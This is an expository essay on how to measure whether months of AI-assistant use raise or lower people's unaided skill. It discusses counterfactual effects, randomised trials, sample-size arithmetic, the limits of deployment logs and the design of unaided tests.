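# Measuring long-run unaided user competence from deployed assistant data

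## The quantity to be measured and the two gaps in the logs

Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude keep deployment logs, which record what users typed, what the assistant replied and, in some products, what users did with the reply. These logs contain a good deal of evidence about whether the assistant helped with the task at hand. They do not record whether months of such help leave a person more or less able to do the same work alone. Developers who want to train assistants on people's long-run outcomes would have to measure this.

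*Unaided competence* is how well a person performs a given kind of task with no AI assistant available. *Aided performance* is how well the person and the assistant perform it together. Long before chatbots, psychologists made a similar distinction between performance, which is observed during practice, and learning, which is the change that lasts after a delay and under new conditions.

A junior programmer might use an assistant every working day for her first six months in a job. Her aided performance is easy to see in the features that work, the bugs closed and the hours spent. Her unaided competence is what she could write, read and debug without the assistant. Over the six months, her output could rise steadily while her unaided competence rose, stalled or fell.

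*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a small trial in which 52 developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks in an unfamiliar Python library. A randomly chosen group could ask an AI assistant for help, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports that the assisted group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the unassisted group 67 percent. The assisted group also finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance. The quiz came minutes after the tasks, and more than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience (Anthropic calls them "mostly junior"), so the result is little evidence of how a beginner would do in month six. It does show that a finished task is poor evidence of what the person who did it could do alone.

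### One notation, three questions

Let Y(t, h) be the score the programmer would get at time t on an *unaided test*, a set of tasks she does without access to the assistant, if her history of assistance up to then had been h. The history covers which assistant she had, how often she used it and for what. Statisticians call Y(t, h) a potential outcome. It is defined both for her actual history and for histories she did not have, and her score under one of those other histories is a *counterfactual*.

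Count t in months and consider three histories: A, six months with the present assistant; B, six months with another *assistant version* (a different model, system prompt or response rule, say one that offers a hint before it offers code); and N, six months with no assistant. Write Y(0) for her score before she starts. People who ask what the assistant did to her skills may then mean any of three things:

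- The *access effect*, Y(6, A) − Y(6, N): how her score differs from what it would have been with no assistant.
- The *version effect*, Y(6, B) − Y(6, A): how her score would have differed had she used the other version.
- Her change over time, Y(6, A) − Y(0): how her score differs from what it was at the start.

Some invented scores out of 100 help to keep these apart.

| Quantity | Invented score | In the logs? | Could a test of this programmer supply it? |
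|---|---|---|---|
| Y(0) | 50 | No | Yes, before she starts |
| Y(6, A) | 60 | No | Yes, at month six |
| Y(6, B) | 63 | No | No, she used A |
| Y(6, N) | 66 | No | No, she used A |

On these numbers, her change over time is +10 points. She would have improved by 16 points without the assistant, so the access effect is −6. The version effect is +3, although version B would also have left her 3 points worse off than no assistant. A developer choosing between A and B needs the version effect, while an employer deciding whether to give beginners an assistant needs the access effect. Her own sense of progress reflects, at best, her change over time, so it can't be used to estimate either effect.

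With real data, it is easy to confuse change with effect. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) discusses a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, in which doctors' rate of detecting adenomas (growths that can turn cancerous) without AI help fell from 28.4 percent before their centres introduced AI to 22.4 percent afterwards. The drop is worrying, but other things at the centres may have changed over the same period, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from the effect of AI.

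### Two gaps, two remedies

The third column of the table reads "No" in all four rows because nobody has recorded the unaided score. This is the first gap. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that deployment data cover tasks, patterns of interaction and immediate outputs, but not what users could do unassisted before or after a period of use. Fan's main example, the Anthropic Economic Index, draws on more than four million conversations, but a large sample does not help because the programmer's log is empty on any day she works without the assistant. The exceptions Fan found are platforms with built-in assessment, such as an adaptive-learning service with proctored tests and a competitive-programming site with ratings. General-purpose assistants have nothing equivalent, and inferring the missing score from aided work introduces its own errors.

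This gap is a practical one. Somebody could sit the programmer down in month six, switch the assistant off and test her.

The other gap is in the last column, and more testing cannot close it. The programmer used version A for six months, so her score after six months with B, or with no assistant, does not exist. Even a company that tested every user every month would observe Y(t, h) only for the history each user actually had, while every effect is a difference in Y between two histories.

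The two gaps also need separate remedies. Testing users without the assistant supplies the missing score, while a comparison group is needed to stand in for the missing counterfactual history. Companies already run many randomised experiments comparing assistant versions. If the outcome comes from the logs (ratings, return visits, accepted code), such an experiment addresses the counterfactual but does not measure the unaided score.

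### What randomisation buys

Other people can stand in for the programmer's missing history only if they resemble her group in everything else that matters, and they usually do not. A *confounder* is something that influences both how much a person uses the assistant and how well the person later performs. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that participants who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles in the middle phase later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, against 3.86 for participants who had not asked. This raw gap could mean that the help held them back, or that slower solvers asked for help because they were slower. The study goes on to model initial ability separately.

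Random assignment breaks the link. If a coin flip determines who gets the assistant, the two groups differ only by chance in prior skill, motivation and everything else, so the difference between their average test scores estimates the average of Y(6, A) − Y(6, N). We still can't know the effect on any individual, such as the programmer's −6.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a small trial of this kind, which illustrates the remaining statistics. In supervised computer labs, 211 Middlebury College undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay on it. Students were randomly assigned to a lab that allowed generative AI or one that forbade it. All students then took a short test without AI, and about a week later they took a longer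 test and wrote a new essay, again without AI.

Students in labs that allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the immediate test than the other group, which averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

About a third of the students who could use AI did not. Contractor and Reyes still count them in the AI group, so the result is an *intention-to-treat effect*, the difference between randomly assigned groups regardless of what people then did. Dropping these students would reintroduce confounding, because they chose not to use AI. If permission to use AI matters only through actual use, dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the increase in use gives the effect of use itself. Assignment raised use by 67 percentage points, so an intention-to-treat effect of 0.27 standard deviations implies an effect of 0.27 / 0.67, or about 0.40 standard deviations, for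 the students whose use depended on the assignment.

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread between people, and researchers divide by it to compare tests with different scales. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.27 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Comparing gains in SDs can be a little misleading. Contractor and Reyes report a gain of 0.27 SD both immediately and a week later, but in percentage points about three quarters of the gain remained. Scores on the second test were less spread out, probably because it had ten questions instead of five, so a smaller gain in points equaled the same number of SDs.

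Both groups did worse after a week than on the day itself, and the control group's score fell from 56.3 to 49.5 percent. The effect of access was still positive, so this is the reverse of the invented programmer's case.

How many people such a study needs depends on the size of the effect it is looking for. With n people in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n) SD. Researchers conventionally want an 80 percent chance (the *power* of the study) of detecting a real effect with a test that raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time. For that, the true effect d has to be about 2.8 standard errors, and solving d = 2.8 × √(2/n) for n gives roughly 16/d² people per group:

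- for 0.4 SD, 100 per group;
- for 0.2 SD, 400 per group;
- for 0.1 SD, 1,600 per group.

Under this rule, halving the effect size quadruples the required sample size. A study of 211 students in two equal groups can detect effects of about 0.39 SD, while a true effect of 0.27 SD would require about 220 students per group. Contractor and Reyes gained some precision by adjusting for students' prior grades and similar data, but their p-values of 0.034 and 0.027 are not overwhelming evidence, and small studies that reach significance tend to overstate the effect. Fan suggests that studies linking ordinary use to later skills should plan for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 SD, and therefore for thousands of participants.

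### The sign is not given in advance

Studies disagree on whether assistance erodes skill or builds it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found the opposite of what Contractor and Reyes found. They recruited 1,222 people online for three randomised trials that lasted 13 to 15 minutes each. In every trial, one group worked through practice problems with a GPT-5 assistant in a sidebar that would give the answer on request. The assistant was then removed, and both groups attempted three more problems alone.

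| Trial | People analysed | Unaided solve rate after AI | Control group | Difference in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 |

The first row is the least reliable. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with an assistant could solve three without knowing any fractions. The exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so the trial compared a filtered group with a nearly unfiltered one. The second trial based exclusions on a pretest that everyone took without help. The difference shrank by more than half but remained statistically significant (p = 0.019).

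Part of the measured loss may be a loss of willingness to try. Participants could skip problems without penalty, their pay did not depend on correct answers, and a skip counted as a wrong answer. In two of the three trials, the people who had lost their assistant skipped significantly more often. Liu and colleagues stress persistence as much as ability. An observer may not be able to tell whether the programmer gave up on a bug or was unable to fix it, but the two could have different causes and remedies.

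Students in the AI-allowed labs were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could explain at most about a third of the immediate gain.

The two studies differ in their participants, model, material, incentives and delay before testing, so we can't tell from these two alone why their results point in opposite directions. One plausible explanation is that the assistant replaced different work in each. In the fraction trials, participants practiced by producing answers, and the assistant could produce them all. In the Middlebury trial, students had something to read and understand, and they most often used AI to have concepts explained. In both studies, participants who sought explanations or hints scored better unaided than those who had the AI do the work, but participants chose how to use it, so the confounding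 problem applies fully to this comparison.

Other trials also leave it unclear whether the effect is positive or negative. Contractor and Reyes compare their estimates with 22 others from 13 randomised experiments and report a pooled mean of +0.18 SD, but individual results vary widely on both sides of zero. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), another randomised experiment, found that less educated participants kept modest gains after the AI was removed, with no sign of harm. These settings differ too much for the average to predict the effect in any one of them, especially for a junior programmer.

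None of this is long-run evidence either. "Long-run" can refer to the length of exposure or to the delay before the test, and the trials are short on both. Participants in the trials by Liu and colleagues had the assistant for less than 15 minutes and took the test immediately. The Middlebury students had it for 35 minutes and took the test a week later. If the programmer uses her assistant for one hour on each of about 125 working days, 35 minutes is roughly half a percent of her exposure. Some trials have waited longer. Fan cites one by Barcaui in which 120 students took a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with a chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower. It would be absurd to multiply a one-session effect by 125, but we would be guessing if we assumed that the effect fades. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effects they found last for hours or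 accumulate with daily use.

### Why a reward from the conversation misses both results

Developers train assistants partly by reinforcement learning, in which they score replies and adjust the model towards those that score higher. The score, or reward, normally comes from inside the conversation. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a paper on learning from ordinary chats, divides each conversation into units of the history so far, the assistant's reply and the user's next message, which serves as the feedback. If the programmer writes back that the code runs, that counts in the reply's favour. The calculation leaves out anything that happens to her after her last message.

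*Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) criticises training that favours immediate rewards over the long-term value of a conversation, but "long-term" there means later in the same dialogue. The paper's reward includes a prediction, at each turn, of whether the user is about to leave.

Such a reward would have misjudged both trials. In the trial by Liu and colleagues, participants solved more problems and skipped fewer while they had the assistant than the control group did without it. Any score based on solved problems or satisfied users would have counted those sessions as successes, but the loss came after the assistant was removed. At Middlebury, the essays that students wrote with AI were hardly better than the control group's (+0.17 SD in overall quality, well within chance). A week later, writing alone, the same students did significantly better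 on style and on relevance to the prompt. A reward based on essay quality would have missed most of that gain. It would have been most misleading for students who had the AI do the work for them. Their essays were 0.54 SD better than the control group's while they had the AI, but only 0.02 SD better once they did not, so the reward would have favoured a use of AI with almost no lasting benefit.

A developer who rewards hints over answers without measuring competence is assuming that hints leave users more competent than answers do. But the Middlebury students gained with an ordinary chatbot that would answer anything. Testing the assumption requires an unaided score from well after the conversations and a comparison with people who had a different history of use. Both are needed whether the result is assigned to a user's series of sessions or to an assistant version.

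## Estimating unaided skill from aided work

Testing people without their assistant takes time, and many users would decline. Developers therefore have good reason to ask whether they can estimate unaided skill from the logs they already keep.

A chat log for the programmer in the previous section contains her prompts and when she sent them. It shows what she wanted (an explanation, a hint, a finished function) and often where she went wrong, because people paste in broken code and error messages. If the assistant is built into her code editor, the log may also include what she typed before asking and how she edited the code she received. It leaves out what she did elsewhere, such as fixing bugs without asking, consulting a colleague, or thinking for twenty minutes before her first prompt. It usually leaves out the outcome too, because she may have stopped sending prompts when the code worked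 or when she gave up. Fan points out that none of the usage datasets covered in that review records what the user already knew, so an expert who delegates a function she could easily check looks the same as a novice who could not check it.

### How little a success reveals

Suppose the log did record whether each task succeeded. Let s be the probability that the programmer would solve a task alone, and h the probability that the assistant would. If the task gets done whenever either of them would have solved it, and their failures are independent, then

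aided success = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − h).

With a good assistant, say h = 0.95, a programmer succeeds on 97 percent of her tasks if s = 0.4 and on 98 percent if s = 0.6. Increasing her own skill by half raises her success rate by only one percentage point.

With 80 percent power and a 5 percent false alarm rate, as in the previous section, telling two success rates p₁ and p₂ apart requires about 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² tasks per group.

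| Assistant's success rate h | Success if s = 0.4 | Success if s = 0.6 | Tasks needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaided) | 40% | 60% | 94 |
| 0.50 | 70% | 80% | 290 |
| 0.80 | 88% | 92% | 880 |
| 0.95 | 97% | 98% | 3,800 |
| 0.99 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 19,500 |

The two groups could be two sets of users or two periods in one person's work. At ten tasks a day, the programmer would need 380 working days, about a year and a half, to complete 3,800 tasks, and her skill would very likely change in that time.

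The general rule comes from Fisher information, which measures how much one observation narrows down an unknown quantity. For a task that either succeeds or fails, it equals the squared slope of the success probability p with respect to s, divided by p(1 − p). The slope here is 1 − h, and the failure probability 1 − p is (1 − s)(1 − h), so one factor of 1 − h cancels and leaves

information per task = (1 − h) / [(1 − s) p].

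This goes to zero as h approaches 1, so a record of successes is a poorer guide to the user's unaided skill when the assistant is better. At s = 0.5 and h = 0.95, an aided task carries about 1/39 of the information in an unaided one.

The calculation assumed that h is known exactly. A success rate of 97 percent also results from s = 0.6 and h = 0.925, so a developer who is unsure of h by two and a half points can't tell s = 0.4 from s = 0.6, however many tasks the log contains. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, meaning that two different states of the world produce the same data. The value of h is hard to estimate because it depends on which tasks people bring and changes with each new model. The success labels need the same precision. A classifier that wrongly marks one extra success in a hundred as a failure for only one group can create or hide the whole difference.

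The formula assumes that failures are independent, which is probably false. If the programmer tends to fail on the same tasks as the assistant, her skill affects the results even less. The formula also implies that the assistant never makes results worse. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants using GPT-4 were 19 percent less likely to reach a correct solution on a task beyond the model's abilities. Results on such tasks do depend on the person, but mainly on whether she catches the assistant's error, which is a different skill from doing the task alone.

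Finished work also varies in quality, so a reader may learn more from it than from knowing only whether the task succeeded. Yao cites experiments by Cowgill and colleagues on hiring and start-up investing, in which giving applicants ChatGPT reduced screening accuracy by 4 to 9 percent. Even a drop this small could remove most of the useful signal if the evaluators were only slightly better than chance without ChatGPT.

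Aided results can even move in the opposite direction from skill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of problem on ALEKS, a mathematics platform owned by McGraw Hill, where four of the paper's five authors work. Students can paste word problems into a chatbot, but they have to manipulate graph problems on screen. In supervised college placement tests, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. In unsupervised tests, these relative odds rose by 85 percent. Anyone with only the unsupervised records would have concluded that students were getting better at word problems.

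The estimated fall is imprecise (the confidence interval runs from 2 to 44 percent), and Rismanchian and colleagues infer AI use from the pattern without observing it. The supervised and unsupervised sessions may also have drawn different students. But a fall in s together with a rise in h would move word-problem results in opposite directions in the two kinds of session after ChatGPT's release, and it is hard to see why a difference between students would do so.

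### Models of hidden ability

Psychologists have long estimated abilities that they cannot observe directly, and their standard tool is *item response theory*. *AUDITA* (2026), which compares people with AI systems at answering questions about audio, uses the common two-parameter version:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong from weak respondents. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. Someone one unit above it has a 73 percent chance if a = 1 and an 88 percent chance if a = 2. Fitting the model means finding the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. Adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change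 the probabilities, so researchers have to fix the scale, for example by setting average ability to zero.

An assistant can be added to this model in two ways, both awkward. The aided-success formula rearranges to h + (1 − h)s, which is the form test designers use for multiple-choice questions, with h as the chance of guessing right. With four options, h is about 0.25. In a log of aided tasks, h is 0.95, so the log is like a multiple-choice test on which someone who guessed every answer would score 95 percent.

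Alternatively, help might act like extra ability, so that the chance of success depends on θ + g − b, where g is the boost from the assistant. We can then estimate only the sum θ + g from aided tasks. If everyone gets the same boost, this sum still ranks users correctly by θ, which may be enough for some purposes, but it can't show whether θ has changed over time. A better model released in month three raises g, which looks the same in the data as every user having learned something. Comparing two assistant versions has the same problem, because they may well differ in g. Only tasks done without the assistant, where g is zero, can separate θ from g.

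*Knowledge tracing* was designed to follow learning as it happens. *KT Learning Lab 1*, a teaching page, credits the classic treatment to Corbett and Anderson in 1995. The method uses four probabilities for each skill: that the student knows it at the start, learns it at each opportunity to practise, guesses right without knowing it, and slips despite knowing it.

Suppose a student has an estimated 0.40 chance of knowing the skill, with a guess rate of 0.20 and a slip rate of 0.10. A correct answer could come from knowledge (0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36) or from a guess (0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12). After a correct answer, the chance that the student knows the skill is 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75. A 0.10 chance of learning from the problem itself raises this to 0.775.

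If the student uses an assistant with h = 0.95, the formula above gives an effective guess rate of 0.96 and a slip rate of 0.005, and the same correct answer moves the estimate from 0.40 to only 0.41. Tutoring software with no record of the assistant would keep using the old rates, and three copied answers would raise its estimate to 0.99. Rismanchian and colleagues warn that ALEKS may have this problem and credit students with mastery they don't have.

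### Help as evidence of skill

Requests for help may be better evidence of unaided skill than success on aided work. Older tutoring programs supplied their own hints, so their designers had a full record of who had received help and when. But *Enhancing a Student Productivity Model for Adaptive Problem-Solving Assistance* (2022) reports that most early knowledge-tracing models either ignored hints or scored a hint request as a wrong answer. Later models included the number of hints and attempts a student had needed on the previous question.

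Scoring a hint request as an error ignores what the hint may teach, though it is a defensible approximation because students who ask for a hint often could not have solved the problem. *Does help help?* (Beck, Chang and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes between help that supports the current attempt and help that teaches knowledge the student can use on later problems, and the same hint may do both. In knowledge tracing, supporting the attempt would raise the guess rate on the current problem, while teaching would raise the chance of learning. Separating the two effects requires later problems that the student attempts without help.

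Hint requests can predict scores on an unaided exam quite well. Feng, Heffernan and Koedinger, in *Addressing the Testing Challenge with a Web-Based E-Assessment System*, studied 417 Massachusetts pupils who practised with a tutoring program called ASSISTment for about nine sessions each in the 2004–2005 school year. A pupil's average number of hint requests had a correlation of −0.63 with their score on the state mathematics exam. A model that used only the share of original questions answered correctly explained 57 percent of the variation in exam scores. Adding attempts, time, hint requests and performance on the tutoring questions raised this to 66 percent, compared with 59 percent for two paper practice tests. That comparison favours the program, because pupils spent about twice as long on it as on the paper tests. Several groups have worked on the same problem, and Junker (2006) considers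 ten models for it.

These results are encouraging, but ASSISTment had advantages that a general-purpose assistant lacks. Its questions came from past versions of the exam it was predicting. Each problem began with the original question, and tutoring started only after a mistake or a request for help, so the program also recorded problems that pupils solved alone. Feng and colleagues also had exam scores for the same pupils and could use them to weight each measure. Even with these advantages, the typical prediction error was about 0.58 SD.

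*Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology* (2018) notes that a hint request reflects both how hard the student found the problem and how readily that student turns to hints. To isolate the second, it divides the number of problems on which the student requested a hint by the number on which the student either requested a hint or made an error, which excludes problems the student found easy. A chat log supplies the numerator of such a ratio but not the denominator, because it omits the errors the programmer makes on days when she does not ask for help.

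Requests can still predict skill without causing it. But a predictor fitted to old habits will fail when the habits change. If the developer moves the assistant from a separate window into the code editor, the programmer will probably ask for help more often, even if their skill stays the same. A model that links more requests to lower skill would then wrongly estimate that the programmer's skill had declined.

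### Independent effort in the puzzle experiment

The logic-puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* directly tested how well aided performance predicts later unaided performance. Its 124 participants used five logical constraints to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, then completed a 20-minute middle phase, then worked alone again. In the middle phase, one group had no help, while two others could ask a simulated "AI", which was always right, to reveal the position of a randomly chosen object. Participants earned one point for each solved puzzle. They lost 0.1 points per request in one assisted group and 0.18 in the other.

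The researchers used participants' rate of correct objects per minute in the middle phase to predict their rate in the final phase. On average, the predictions were 0.22 too high for participants who had requested help and 0.15 too low for those who had not.

The errors have opposite signs partly because a regression line fitted to everyone has errors that average to zero, so overestimating one group requires underestimating the other. The more informative result is the gap of 0.37 between the two groups' errors. The groups' actual final rates differed by 0.44, so their rates in the assisted middle phase accounted for only 0.07 of the difference, and someone judging them from that phase alone would have missed most of it.

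To estimate how much each person had learned, the study used a Bayesian model, which starts with a rough distribution for each unknown and updates it with the data. The model has three steps:

- Initial ability θ₁ is inferred from accuracy and speed in the first phase. Accuracy is a baseline plus θ₁ plus noise, and the logarithm of response time is a baseline minus θ₁ plus noise.
- The change in ability is δ = α₀ + α₁θ₁ + α₂ × (solo share) + noise, where solo share is the average fraction of the time on a problem that a person worked before asking for help.
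- Final ability is θ₃ = θ₁ + δ, which predicts accuracy and speed in the last phase in the same way as θ₁ does in the first.

The coefficient on solo share was 0.125, with a 95 percent interval from 0.002 to 0.246. When the researchers replaced solo share with the number of help requests, the coefficient was 0.0004, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.12. Improvement was therefore related to how long people tried before asking, but not to how often they asked.

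The interval for solo share barely excludes zero, though, and participants chose how long to try. In tests on participants left out of the fitting, solo share reduced the squared error for final accuracy only from 0.831, with the model that used help requests, to 0.809. The randomised comparison provides even weaker evidence. From the first phase to the last, rates rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. This ordering fits the idea that help displaced practice, but even the largest difference, between no AI and cheap help, was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

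All these predictions also used an unaided score from the first phase, which a deployment log does not have. Solo share is hard to recover from a chat log, because nobody records when the programmer started thinking about a bug. Even with a start time, a programmer who sent no messages for an hour before a prompt could have been working on the bug or taking a break. The experimenters could exclude 14 people whose screen records suggested inattention, but a developer with only chat timestamps could not.

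### What people say to the assistant

The wording of a request is in every chat log, which makes it a more practical signal than solo share. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) studied this signal with two board games. Participants solved an endgame puzzle with a GPT-5.5 assistant, then tried similar puzzles alone. The assistant coached them but would name a move if asked, and the researchers gave it the best next move so that its advice would be reliable.

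An exploratory study of 139 Connect Four players suggested that two kinds of message mattered: thinking aloud ("If I go there, they can block...") and asking for the solution ("What should I do now?"). Li and colleagues then tested both in a second study, with 111 Othello players. The outcome was a player's average number of discs at the end of two unaided games.

| Share of a player's messages | Correlation with aided score | Correlation with unaided score |
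|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Asking for the solution | +0.38 | −0.22 |

Players who often asked for the solution did better with the assistant and worse without it. The kind of request thus gave information about unaided skill that the aided score did not, and in this case the aided score was misleading.

The correlations are too small to predict an individual's skill well. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13 percent of the variation, so knowing how much a player thought aloud would reduce the typical error in predicting the player's relative standing by about 7 percent. Thinking aloud, the more useful signal, is also harder for software to recognise. Li and colleagues used a panel of three language models to label the messages and compared the labels with a human coder's. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.94 for solution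 requests and 0.62 for thinking aloud.

Li and colleagues also did not assign players to think aloud, so better players may simply have had more thoughts to share. To check for this, they adjusted for three measures taken before the assistant became available: whether the first move was correct, how confident the player was in it, and how skilled the player claimed to be. The adjustment hardly changed the result. In Othello, however, these measures did not predict the unaided score either, so they were poor controls for skill. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a general disposition to engage with the board could produce both the talking and the later success.

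The comparison with 100 people who never had an assistant is similarly ambiguous. On average, the assisted players did about as well as this group in the unaided games, holding 0.25 discs more, which is well within chance. Those who thought aloud in at least 40 percent of their messages held 1.78 discs more. But these players had selected themselves by thinking aloud, and the comparison group was not selected this way.

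Board games are also a favourable setting for this research. Every move has a correct answer, the unaided puzzles closely resemble the aided one, and the test comes minutes after the conversation. Li and colleagues also excluded self-declared experts and people who scored poorly on a prompt-writing task. The programmer's work has none of these advantages. She might ask for a finished function because she could not write it, or because she has written many like it and wants to save time.

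### Calibrating a predictor on real work

Competitive programming is a case closer to hers, and there the same behaviour does seem to mean different things for different people. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site, and used their submissions to build an index of AI-style practice. Users score higher on it when they solve more problems at the first attempt, make fewer attempts per problem and make fewer quick debugging retries. Among ordinary users, a score one standard deviation higher after ChatGPT's release went with rating gains about 18 points smaller, a difference equal to about 6 percent of the average gain. Among users who had reached elite contests that forbid AI, the association was smaller and not statistically significant.

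In one of those contests, the relationship was reversed. Among entrants who had started in the AI era, a larger shift towards AI-style practice went with higher team scores, although the evidence is thin (p = 0.055). Yao attributes this to the qualifying rounds, which remove people who let AI replace their practice and keep those who use it to practise more effectively. That may be right, but Yao does not observe AI use, and very good programmers also produce clean first submissions without any help. Whatever the cause, a predictor fitted to one of these populations could get the direction wrong when applied to the other.

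A usable predictor of unaided skill would need unaided scores from a sample of the people it is meant for, on the kinds of tasks they bring to the assistant. Fan proposes linking consenting students' conversations to unaided tests on the same topics, including a delayed test and new kinds of problems. The students would also take a test of initial ability. Software would label each turn of the conversations by topic and by who did the planning, writing, checking and correcting.

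Two of Fan's own pilots failed in ways that explain these demands. In one, a simple rule classified work tasks by their leading verbs. Two people who read the full descriptions agreed well with each other (0.80 on the same kind of scale as above) but much less with the rule (0.49). The other used conversations and course grades from 181 students. The students scored much higher on assignments, where AI was available, than on supervised exams, but the assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so Fan could not attribute the gap to AI.

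A predictor that is right on average across all users can still be wrong about the difference between groups. In the puzzle experiment, the regression's estimate of the difference between people who had used help and people who had not was off by 0.37. A developer who wants to compare two assistant versions needs the predictor's errors to be the same under both, and can check this only by testing some users of each version unaided. A new version may change how people ask, how long they try first and how much they explain, which are the signals the predictor relies on. The check then has to be repeated with new unaided scores.

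## Testing users without the assistant

To get unaided scores, a developer has to ask some users to work alone. It could invite them to spend twenty minutes fixing bugs, for pay, with the assistant turned off. The programmer from the earlier sections would get an invitation before she starts using version A or B, and again at months three, six and nine. By month nine both groups would have moved to the same version, so the last test would show whether any difference between them lasts.

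The developer should invite a random sample of everyone who received a version, including people who have since stopped using it, on dates fixed in advance. Inviting people when they open the app would favour heavy users, and inviting them after a failed session would favour people who are struggling. A version that changes how often users open the app or have failed sessions would then also change who takes the test.

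Both groups need to be tested on the same skill, so it should be chosen from what users did before they received either version. For instance, anyone who used to ask about Python could get Python bugs. If the test were instead based on what each user has been doing with the assistant since then, the groups could get different tests, because version B may lead people to bring different tasks.

The rules also have to define "alone". Unaided users can't use AI assistants, but they can use documentation and search engines, which now show AI answers above their results. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial whose control group could use Google Search and YouTube, but with the AI overviews disabled. That seems a sensible rule.

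Suppose the developer writes 120 debugging problems and tries them on people working alone to learn how hard each one is. It can then assemble *parallel forms* from this pool, sets of different problems with the same mix of topics and the same average difficulty. Half the users take form 1 at the start and form 2 at month six, and the other half take them in the reverse order. If form 2 turns out to be slightly harder, the difference cancels out when the change in scores is averaged across the two halves.

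### Same task, near transfer, far transfer

Suppose the assistant once helped the programmer repair a function that misread European dates. In a *same-task* item, she would repair that function again. In a *near-transfer* item, she would repair a different function with a related bug, perhaps one that confuses time zones. In a *far-transfer* item, she might have to find a fault in code written in a language she has never used with the assistant.

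She could pass the same-task item by remembering the assistant's answer. Sutrop, in *Vajame TI-hüppes ka hariduslikku tarkust*, an essay on AI in Estonian schools, points out that a student can hand in a flawless text without being able to rebuild its reasoning or use the knowledge in a new situation. Many other things affect scores on far-transfer items, so six months with one version of the assistant rather than another would probably make little difference, and a null result would be weak evidence about her Python skills. Near-transfer items come closest to measuring unaided competence at a given kind of task, so they should usually supply the main score.

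The type of test item could determine which version of the assistant scores higher. Users of a version that gives them finished code might remember more solutions, while users of one that explains might be better at fixing new bugs. The developer therefore has to choose the main item type before seeing any results.

### How many problems each person needs

If each debugging problem takes four minutes, a twenty-minute test has room for only five, and a score out of five depends a good deal on luck. The *reliability* of a test is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, so a reliability of 0.5 means that half the variation is noise.

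Lengthening a test by a factor of k multiplies the variance due to real differences by k², because each person's advantage or disadvantage repeats on every part. It multiplies the noise variance only by k, because independent errors partly cancel. If the original reliability is r, the new one is therefore

k r / (1 + (k − 1) r).

Under the Spearman–Brown formula, extending a 5-item test with a reliability of 0.5 to 20 similar items (k = 20/5 = 4) raises its reliability to 4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8.

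A comparison of groups can use a much noisier test than a judgement about one person can. If two versions differ by d SDs of underlying skill, noise shrinks the observed difference to d√r. The earlier rule of 16/d² people per group then becomes 16/(d²r). The table applies this to an effect of 0.2 SD.

| Items per person | Reliability | Typical error in one person's score, in SDs of skill | People needed per group | Total answers per group |
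|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 800 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 600 | 6,000 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 45 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 444 | 20,000 |

Comparing groups with a 5-item test instead of a 20-item test requires 60 percent more people but 60 percent fewer answers in total, so short tests are more efficient if the developer can find enough people.

Users can also get different sets of five problems. Suppose the version effect varies from problem to problem with an SD of 0.2. If everyone gets the same five, the estimate for debugging in general will typically be off by 0.2/√5, or about 0.09, however many people take the test. Spreading all 120 problems across the group at random reduces this to about 0.02. Some people will draw harder problems than others, which adds noise to their scores. Random assignment prevents this noise from favouring either version, and the difficulty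 estimates from the trial run can be used to remove most of it.

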